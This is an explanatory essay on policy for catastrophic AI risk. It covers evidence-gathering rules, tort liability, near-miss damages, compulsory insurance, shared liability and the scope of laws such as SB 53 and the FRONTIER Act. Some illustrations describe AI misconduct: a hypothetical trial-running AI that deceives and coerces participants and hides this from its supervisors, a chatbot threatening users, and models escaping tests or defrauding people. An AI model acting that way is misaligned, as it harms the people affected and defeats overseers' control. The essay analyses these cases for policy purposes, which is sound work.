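Several critics of AI regulation have argued that possible future harms do not justify costs today. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. He wanted policy to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had urged him to reject the bill, wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado said governments should leave existing rules in place until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check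 the estimate against.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all of these critics and reply that requiring strong evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from appearing. Developers hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions behind it. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since a future claimant could use the documents in court. Without a duty to keep records, a firm may therefore face less legal risk if it knows less about those dangers.

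Researchers add to the bias because they tend to study what is easy to measure, and many work for AI companies or receive money from them. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to discount warnings.

Casper and colleagues then separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. The researchers accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they argue that it is a reason not to delay process regulation, which is meant to fill gaps in the evidence. They propose 15 measures, including registering advanced models, outside risk assessments,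 incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute for AI safety. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that cover several more.

They direct some of their sharpest criticism at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which said that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They call its proposals too vague and object that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The same 17 researchers, with three more, published a fuller version in July 2025 with a statement of industry interests. It urges governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harms after release, and legally protect independent researchers who probe models in good faith, so it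 can no longer be described as a call to wait. Narayanan is one of its authors, so he supports better evidence despite his doubts about probabilities.

The two groups now largely agree on these measures, but they differ in emphasis on restrictions. Bommasani's group wants governments to choose interventions supported by good evidence and to concentrate on the risk that AI adds to what a search engine already makes possible. It also warns that industries have used demands for evidence as an excuse for inaction. Casper and colleagues stress that danger much more, citing a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act against tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

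History supports both sides to some extent. The feared harms of tobacco and fossil fuels proved real, so these cases show the harm delay can do, but not how often early fears are wrong. CEI draws the opposite lesson from climate policy, pointing out that the United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, yet roughly met what would have been its emissions target. Neither side offers a fair count, which would include both false alarms and neglected warnings.

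Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden of process rules. They describe the downside of registering too many models as some extra paperwork, which is fair for a one-page form. But an independent risk assessment takes skilled staff away from other safety work, and a large developer can afford it more easily than a small one. Their answer to the objection that reporting leads to stricter laws later is stronger. If it does, it will be because the reports persuaded legislators, and there is little reason in a democracy to keep that information from them.

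### When to gather evidence instead of restricting

The benzene opinion is more lenient about gathering evidence than about restricting exposure. Stevens noted that OSHA could have set the limit at 5 parts per million and still required air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less, to learn whether the limit was low enough. U.S. Department of Justice lawyers later described a similar situation in cottonseed mills. The Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower dust limits there, but the medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for the workers to protect the most susceptible and to find out how large the risk was.

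An invented example shows how a reporting rule can be worthwhile when a restriction is not. A restriction on some AI activity would cost $2 billion a year. There is a 10% chance that the activity is dangerous, in which case the restriction would prevent an expected $10 billion in losses a year. Otherwise it would prevent nothing. The expected benefit of restricting now is therefore $1 billion a year, which is less than the cost, so the government should not do it.

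Suppose the government instead spends $20 million on a year of mandatory reports before deding about the following year. If the reports always revealed the truth, the government would restrict the activity only in the dangerous case and gain $8 billion by doing so. Since that case has a 10% chance, the reports would be worth $800 million on average, or 40 times their cost. Real reports are less reliable. If they detect the danger only a quarter of the time, their value falls to $200 million. If they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the harmless cases, the government loses an average of $180 million to needless restrictions. That leaves $20 million, which equals the cost of the reports.

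A rule that only gathers evidence is justified when it is cheap and its results could change a decision, are reliable enough to improve it, and arrive before the harm does. The information should also be something that firms have or could easily produce, but would not otherwise share. Incident reports on AI agents meet most of these conditions, since the incidents are already happening and developers hold the records. A yearly essay from each developer on the probability of human extinction would be hard to justify, because no regulator could tell a good estimate from a poor one.

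Experts increasingly favour rules of this sort. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, argued that carefully designed policy can speed up scientific understanding. The same year, he signed SB 53, which requires published safety frameworks and incident reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, likewise asks policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

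Gathering evidence is a poor substitute for restricting an activity when the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. An incident report on an engineered pandemic would come too late to prevent it. Regulators of such risks have to rely on tests and on evidence about individual steps toward the harm, and may have to restrict a dangerous activity before the evidence is complete. This is easier to justify if the restriction is narrow, imposes little burden and is easy to reverse.

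Research can also become an excuse for never deciding, as it did with tobacco. A legislature can reduce this risk by setting a date for a decision or by passing a trigger rule. A trigger rule imposes a duty only once a specified capability, test result or event has been observed.

In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats. It was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and many diabetics depended on it. Congress blocked the ban for 18 months, ordered more research and required a warning label in the meantime. It extended the deadline several times. Researchers eventually found that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

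## Testing whether liability is enough

Before passing a new rule, a legislature should check whether existing law already makes developers careful enough. Under tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, an AI developer must take reasonable care not to hurt people or damage their property, even if it has no contract with them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a developer could plausibly owe damages today if it tested a model carelessly and the model released a computer worm that spread to millions of machines.

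In theory, the threat of lawsuits could make regulation unnecessary. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance and reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, its expected liability would fall by the same amount, so it would buy the precaution without a regulator requiring it.

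*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the general form of this result. If a firm spends x on care, p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident and h is the harm, the expected total cost to society is x + p(x) × h. A firm that always pays for the harm bears that total, so the level of care that minimizes the firm's expected cost also minimizes society's. The court needs to know only how much harm occurred.

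### Shavell's four conditions

Real firms do not always pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, identifies four conditions that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better:

- whether firms or the regulator know more about the risk;
- whether a firm could pay for all the harm it might do;
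- whether anyone would sue it;
- what each system costs to run.

Developers usually know more than regulators about how their models behave and what a safeguard would cost. This favours liability for cyberattacks, where a developer can study its own agents' logs. Developers have less of an advantage with biological weapons, because governments hold secret intelligence about attackers and a developer may not recognise which answers would help them. For loss of control, the developer knows its own containment best, but neither developers nor regulators know much about how a more capable system would behave.

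Liability also works only if the firm believes in the risk. If the developer in the example thought the annual chance of catastrophe was 0.01%, it would expect the precaution to save only $50 million a year and would not buy it, even if it could pay the full trillion. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

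Victims can sue a developer only if they can identify it. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it. Shavell shows how higher damages can make up for cases that escape liability. If courts hold the injurer liable with probability q, damages should equal the harm, h, divided by q. If victims could trace only one in four $5 million break-ins, damages in each successful claim would have to be $20 million. People also have no reason to sue when their loss is smaller than the cost of the lawsuit, so an attack that takes a little from many victims may produce no claims.

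After a biological attack, a claimant would first have to trace the pathogen to a user of a particular model. The court might then refuse to hold the developer liable for someone else's crime, especially if it considered the misuse unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it would be hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable when AI companies themselves warn of it. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, and each US state could decide the question differently for AI. The developer is easier to identify after a loss of control over an AI system, at least while the developer is still running it.

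Identifying a defendant may not be enough if the defendant is abroad. In *The limits of liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) notes that a judgment can be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few assets in the victim's country, and that many governments are immune from suit. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. He did not pursue the claim, but even a claim that small raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which country's law applied.

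Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that they cost a dollar or more for each dollar victims receive. But a regulator has to check on firms every year, while a court does nothing until someone is hurt. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) bases its case for negligence law on this difference. Liability saves the most when harms are rare, as catastrophes are, but supervising frontier developers need not cost much because there are only a few of them. If supervising the developer in the example cost $10 million a year, that would be 1% of the expected harm. Running costs matter more for ordinary break-ins, where a regulator might have to inspect thousands of businesses that use AI agents.

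### Harm too large to pay for

Liability for catastrophes fails most clearly when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. If the developer in the example is worth $50 billion, a catastrophe would bankrupt it, but its owners could lose no more than $50 billion.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
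| Expected annual loss at 0.1% | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Expected annual loss at 0.05%, with the precaution | $500 million | $25 million |
| Annual saving from the precaution | $500 million | $25 million |
| Annual cost of the precaution | $100 million | $100 million |

The developer would spend $100 million to save $25 million, so it declines a precaution whose benefit to society is five times its cost. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer were worth at least $200 billion. Some developers belong to companies worth far more than that, but much of a company's market value could vanish after a disaster, when victims would need it.

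The firm has even less incentive to limit the damage. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from getting larger. A measure that cut the loss in this catastrophe from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save society an expected $900 million a year but would save the developer nothing.

This problem doesn't arise for most cyberattacks, because a large developer can easily pay for a $5 million break-in. But it couldn't pay for a pandemic like COVID-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion according to an estimate cited in Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. A developer could pay for a brief loss of control like the escape in July 2026, but after the worst losses of control there might be no functioning court in which to sue. A safety rule avoids the problem because a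 regulator can require the $100 million precaution whether or not the firm could pay for the catastrophe.

### Damages for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, while they still have the money. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of the victims' compensation, when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable one.

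In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each participant a further $20 million.

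The same approach can correct the incentives of the $50 billion developer. Its expected liability is $50 million a year and the expected harm is $1 billion, so near-miss awards must add the other $950 million. If there is a 10% chance each year that a near miss occurs and reaches judgment, the award must be $9.5 billion, which the developer can pay. If the $100 million precaution also halves the chance of a near miss, it now saves the developer the full $500 million a year, so the developer will buy it.

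If the chance that a near miss leads to a court award is only 1% a year, the award must be $95 billion, nearly twice what the developer is worth. The remedy works fully only if that chance is at least 1.9% a year. Weil's example doesn't adjust the award for this chance. If the clinical trial had only a one in ten chance of going wrong and leading to an award, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. To cover the full risk, the award would have had to be $20 billion.

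The proposal also faces legal obstacles. US courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples and that legislation could change the malice requirement. But an ordinary statute cannot remove a constitutional limit, so the proposal would probably need courts to judge a near miss by the harm it could have caused.

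### The case against near-miss damages

The award depends on the annual chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to calculate. If a jury put that chance at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the $9.5 billion award would shrink to about a tenth of its size. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk relies at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury is better placed to make one than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. He also wants safety researchers to develop better methods of estimation. His reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator can often tell that one containment measure is better than another without knowing how likely an escape is, whereas a jury has to estimate the probability of catastrophe to set an award.

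Some catastrophes may not be preceded by any incident that someone can sue over. Weil concedes that his remedy fails if developers and their insurers are confident that near misses will be rare. Biological weapons are probably the hardest case. If police arrest a would-be attacker before any release, the plot may reveal a serious danger but leave nobody with an injury to claim for. For loss of control, the Hugging Face intrusion looks more like the near miss Weil has in mind, because it had an identifiable victim and a defendant able to pay. Even there, a harmful break-in would not be enough for Weil's remedy, and a court would also have to decide how likely a similar failure was to end in catastrophe.

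Developers might also prevent the small accidents without preventing the large one. Suppose a different $100 million measure halved the chance of a near miss but left the chance of catastrophe unchanged. It would still save the developer $475 million a year in expected awards. Hiding near misses would also reduce expected awards. Weil accepts that the cheapest precautions against small harms may not reduce uninsurable risk as much. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but says it could justify other policies. Courts could reduce the problem by making larger awards where precautions against the small harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. A duty to report incidents would make concealment harder.

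### Should liability or regulation come first?

Weil was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who want liability to support regulation and to fill the gap until legislatures enact it. They agree that liability has advantages. Courts have the facts of each case, and companies may find them harder to influence than a single agency because there are so many of them. But most claims settle before a judge can develop the law, and those that don't may take years. Some harms, such as election interference, also give no individual a clear claim.

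Weil sees catastrophic risk as something developers impose on others, like pollution, and thinks the natural remedy is to make them pay for it. Taxes work for greenhouse gases because people can measure emissions, but nobody can measure how much a particular decision at an AI company adds to the risk. He expects AI harms to be easier to trace to a developer than climate damage is to a particular emitter. To address the slowness of courts, he proposes legislation that sets the liability rules in advance, because companies change their behaviour when they expect to have to pay.

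The main disagreement is about what a regulator could usefully require. Weil argues that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so no rules short of a global ban on models above some capability level could ensure safety. Liability, he says, would at least give developers a reason to look for safety measures that don't yet exist. Van der Merwe and colleagues reply in effect that an imperfect precaution is still worth requiring, particularly of a company that wrongly thinks it doesn't need one.

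Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, suggests that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. In his model, a regulator makes mistakes because it knows too little about the risk, while liability is too weak because firms may avoid being sued or be unable to pay. For AI, the case for putting liability first is strongest for break-ins, where developers can afford the losses and learn from them. For mass casualties, that case depends on awards that US courts have not yet made for AI and on near misses that may never happen, so van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument.

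Weil himself names several gaps that other policies would have to fill. Safety research benefits rivals that didn't pay for it, so companies will do too little of it without subsidies or prizes. Courts are also unlikely to hold a developer responsible if it publishes technical details that help rivals catch up and a third company then rushes out a dangerous model.

### Negligence or strict liability

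Under negligence, a firm that causes harm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule in the United States. Courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and have been slow to add to the list. Product liability law contains elements of both, but it is unclear whether US courts will treat AI models as products.

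A court deciding a negligence claim must work out what a careful developer would have done. Industry practice is useful evidence but does not settle the question. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner careless for not having a working radio. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo. The paper argues that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have some legal force because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable.

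In the running example, a court would probably find a developer negligent if it declined a $100 million precaution worth $500 million. A developer that bought the precaution would owe nothing if the catastrophe happened anyway, so it would have little financial reason to reduce the remaining expected harm of $500 million a year by looking for further precautions or releasing fewer risky models. Strict liability gives it a reason to do both because it still has to pay for the remaining harm. Shavell notes that this difference matters most for decisions courts find hard to judge, such as how much research a firm should do.

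However, strict liability can be worse at getting a judgment-proof firm to take a known precaution. The $50 billion developer has an expected liability of $50 million a year. Buying the precaution removes all of that under negligence, but only $25 million of it under strict liability. The developer would therefore buy a $40 million precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. It wouldn't buy a $100 million precaution under either rule.

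Strict liability is simpler for courts because they don't have to decide whether complex technical precautions were adequate. It could also make developers less reluctant to investigate dangers, since a record of what they knew would no longer affect whether they were liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that it would discourage useful innovation, because developers do not receive all the benefits of their products but would pay for all the harm. Weil would subsidise the benefits directly and still make developers pay for the harm.

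Liability can also make customers pay twice for insurance. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many accident victims already have health or other insurance. If the developer insures against the same injuries, customers pay for that cover too, through higher prices. Strict liability would increase this duplication considerably, so it might leave the people it protects worse off overall even if it made AI somewhat safer.

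### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Weil would increase the required cover as models became more dangerous. A developer could not release its model if it could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself. Premiums would also give developers a reason to be careful well before any lawsuit.

Suppose an insurer could cover the full $1 trillion and charged only the expected loss. The $100 million precaution would cut the premium from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so the developer would buy it. With $100 billion of cover, the premium would fall only from $100 million to $50 million, which is less than the precaution would cost, so the developer would not buy it. For the discount to cover that cost, the required cover would have to be at least $200 billion, and the insurer would have to notice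 the precaution and adjust the premium.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would do this. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), they describe how the Department of Homeland Security convened experts in 2012 to discuss expanding the US market for insurance against cyberattacks. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

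The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers mostly sent customers long questionnaires and set premiums by revenue and industry. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) while leaving some old accounts without it. It also had little reason to improve its security if its premium stayed the same. Insurers failed to predict the 2019 and 2020 surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

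In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI to be harder to insure in most respects. There are few public records of losses, the systems change quickly, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Because many businesses rely on the same few models, one failure could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Insurers might respond by excluding catastrophes from coverage, or by helping developers win lawsuits rather than prevent harm. In cyber insurance, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because they feared claimants would use the information. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore prefer mandatory reports and tests, which could also give insurers better data.

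Others are more optimistic about insurers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication common. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that results depend on the design of the market. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that governments require the major developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer jointly owned by the developers. This insurer would have no competitors to undercut its checks, and it could afford experts because it would have only a few large customers. A developer could not satisfy the requirement by setting up an insurer that covered only that developer.

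This design addresses the objection about questionnaires better than the objection about data. A single insurer could inspect a developer's containment measures closely, but it would have no past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. It would also need enough capital to make the required cover credible. Private insurers have a better chance of pricing more accurately over time for ordinary hacking losses, where claims are more frequent and much smaller. An employee of one AI insurance start-up wrote for the Institute for Law & AI that start-ups are already competing to price AI risks and offer cover, but Tech Policy Press reports that other insurers are withdrawing from AI.

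Insurance cannot replace liability, because a company that never has to compensate its victims has little reason to buy cover for their losses. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) criticise the draft for suggesting that insurance could work on its own. The Institute for Law & AI published the comments without adopting them as its own view.

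### Making rivals pay the excess

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes shared residual liability. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. The nuclear industry has a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If an accident costs more than a reactor operator's own insurance covers, all US reactor operators contribute, up to a limit.

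Suppose the developer in the example has rivals worth $450 billion in total. The industry could then pay up to $500 billion of the $1 trillion loss, and its expected liability would be $500 million a year. The $100 million precaution would save the industry $250 million, of which $225 million would go to the rivals. They would gain even if they paid for the precaution themselves, so they would have a strong reason to insist on it.

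Friedman would set each rival's share by its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power and AI revenue. These are easy to obtain but mostly measure size, so a large, careful developer could pay more than a small, reckless one, and better safeguards would not reduce its share. Rivals might also lack the access to check one another's systems, or might use safety checks to obtain secrets and slow a competitor down. Competition authorities would have to decide which forms of cooperation to allow. A catastrophe could also bankrupt several developers at once, including some that had done nothing wrong.

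Price-Anderson also limits the nuclear industry's total liability. Weil opposes such a limit for AI because it would remove developers' incentive to prevent losses above it. Kierans and colleagues also point out that the cap on liability does not limit the harm an accident could cause. They are more interested in using a cap to reward developers that adopt demanding safety standards.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for oversight

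*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar exchange. A developer could opt in to oversight by a private body authorised by government. If the body certified that the developer met a high standard of care, victims could not sue the developer in tort for harm caused by customers who misused its models.

Ball compares AI to electricity and telephone networks, whose providers are generally not liable when customers use them to commit crimes. He also thinks tort law is too unpredictable to govern the development of frontier models. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half the money reaches victims. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine manufacturers, day-care centres and many others struggling to get insurance. The comparison with electricity is imperfect. A power company cannot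 tell what a customer is planning, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and, if it runs the model itself, monitor how people use it.

The protection would cover many cyberattacks and biological attacks, but not most cases of loss of control. Ball accepts that a developer should face liability if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that any liability shield for developers who meet a safety standard would reduce their incentive to do more than the standard requires, and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer are more favourable, showing that when innovation benefits society more than the innovator, meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from liability completely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

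Because Ball's scheme is voluntary, it has difficulty attracting judgment-proof firms. If the catastrophe in the example resulted from a customer's misuse, protection from lawsuits over it would save the developer at most $50 million a year in expected damages, so the developer would not take a $100 million precaution to get that protection. It might join to avoid frequent smaller lawsuits, or because customers valued the certificate, but the incentive to join is weakest for the risks that most need the precaution.

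### The position in the European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and show that a fault had caused their injury, but in most cases they would still have had to prove the fault itself. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, and the European Parliament chose not to contest its withdrawal.

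The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs products put on the market earlier. Member states have until the same date to write the new directive into national law. If a country is late, victims there generally cannot use the directive itself to sue a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law to fit it as far as possible.

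The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable without fault if a defect in its product causes harm, but the victim normally has to prove both the defect and its link to the injury. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries, but the directive doesn't require manufacturers to have enough money to pay.

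It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in. Someone injured because an AI agent disabled a hospital might have a claim. A victim of a biological attack might also have one if they could show that a defective model had contributed to the attack, because a third party's crime does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect.

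Manufacturers have several defences. In most member states, they can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which could matter a great deal when a new model behaves unexpectedly. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is also not liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service, so the directive would probably not cover a model that escaped while its developer was still testing it.

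## Defining which developers, models and harms a rule covers

A legislature that wants a safety rule in addition to liability has to decide whom the rule will cover. If it applied to everyone who trains an AI model, university students would have to write plans for preventing catastrophes. If it applied only to the largest companies, a smaller one could build an equally dangerous model without telling anyone. Legislators usually use risk-based regulation, in which a firm's duties grow with the risk it poses.

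The Hampton Report, a 2005 review of British business inspections, set out an influential version of this approach. A regulator following it scores each firm or activity, such as high, medium or low, by how bad a harm would be and how likely it is, then concentrates its inspections on those with high scores. Food inspectors, for example, might make more visits to a restaurant that has poisoned its customers than to a newsagent that sells chocolate bars.

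Nobody can reliably score speculative AI risks this way. AI laws therefore set their scope by features that are easier to observe, such as a system's purpose, the computing power used to train the model, or the size of the firm.

### Sorting by use, model or firm

The EU AI Act regulates most AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and treats them unfairly as a result. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and few or none for most others. This makes sense when the harm depends on the purpose, since software that is harmless when it recommends films might be unfair when it rejects job applicants.

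Classifying AI systems by use does little to address cyberattack, biological weapons or loss of control. No company sells a model as a tool for making pathogens, and a criminal who uses an ordinary chatbot for that purpose won't file the required paperwork. If a system escapes during testing, it doesn't yet have a use to classify.

The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it sorts mainly by training compute. It presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations presents a systemic risk, but the developer can try to show that the model's capabilities do not present one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent (provision reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). California, New York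 and Illinois set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, which covers fewer models (Mondaq), and none of their laws has a similar presumption.

Compute thresholds appeal to legislators partly because developers know early how much compute a model will need. The Act's Recital 112 (online edition by the law firm Hannes Snellman) notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing resources in advance. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations also exempts hobbyists and most universities, since the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of reaching it at tens of millions of euros.

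A compute threshold can cover all three risks, because one general-purpose model might help a hacker, help a terrorist and escape from its developer. But California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. A model trained only on genetic sequences could fall outside both, however much compute it used and however helpful it was in designing a pathogen.

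US legislators also sort by firm. California and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act looks at the previous three years and has two higher tiers:

- a large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development;
- a very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

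California and the FRONTIER Act count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a corporation cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A company's size is a good guide to whether it can afford an audit, but only a rough guide to how many people could misuse its model and a poor guide to whether the model might escape.

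### What calling a harm a "risk" brings with it

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski argues that lawmakers make a choice when they call AI's harms "risks", and that this choice brings with it "policy baggage", the habits and weaknesses of risk regulation in fields such as environmental law.

Risk regulators usually try to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom ask whether anyone should use it. They also focus on harms they can quantify. Kaminski cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to consider terrorist attacks on reactors because it could not quantify the risk. Quantifying risks can also hide political choices. When US regulators converted the results of animal studies into limits on carcinogens in food, they used a factor of 100, which they had chosen largely by intuition even though it looked scientific.

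Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organizations would judge whether the largest developers had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 4% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $40 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model passes, although few people would call a 4% chance acceptable. The developer can also support its estimate of the benefits with sales figures, but nobody can check the 4% figure.

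Kaminski also describes four models of risk regulation, which have different goals:

- quantitative regulation, which measures harms and weighs costs against benefits;
- democratic oversight, in which the public sees a risk assessment before a project begins, as with US environmental impact statements;
- the Hampton approach, in which a central regulator directs its attention to the highest risks;
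- enterprise risk management, in which a company organises itself to find and reduce its own risks.

The FRONTIER Act combines elements of all four through its test of benefits against risks, its published reports, its tiers and its safety frameworks. Kaminski warns that such goals can conflict. Engineers may write less candid risk assessments if they know outsiders will read them. The bill lets developers redact sensitive material from what they publish, which may encourage candour but leaves the public knowing less.

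Some of her criticisms matter less for catastrophic risks. She wrote mainly about harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which are hard to measure even after they happen, whereas deaths from an explosion are easy to count. She accepts that risk regulation is arguably well suited to precautions against catastrophes, though nobody can foresee them all. She also objects that it often leaves victims without compensation. The FRONTIER Act would give them no new right to sue developers, but it would preserve generally applicable state laws, so most ordinary tort claims should remain available.

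### The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk

The thresholds determine which developers a law covers, and the definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks those developers have to look for. Under the FRONTIER Act, a safety framework only has to address risks that meet the definition, so the definition's wording determines whether the framework has to cover speculative harms.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the bill defines neither word. A harm that nobody has imagined is not foreseeable, so developers would not have to plan for it. Loss of control is easier to call foreseeable because the bill lists it. "Material" is less clear, because the bill doesn't explain whether the size of a harm can make up for its low probability. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing a million people means 100 expected deaths a year, while the same chance of killing 60 people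 means 0.006. A developer that took "material" to mean "fairly likely" could leave most speculative risks out of its framework.

The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Many serious harms might not qualify. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, shops could lose $3 billion in sales without any damage to their property. A spy who used an agent to copy military secrets would leave the originals intact. But the bill counts intangible property, so a court might treat the theft of trade secrets as a loss of property if someone could put a value on them.

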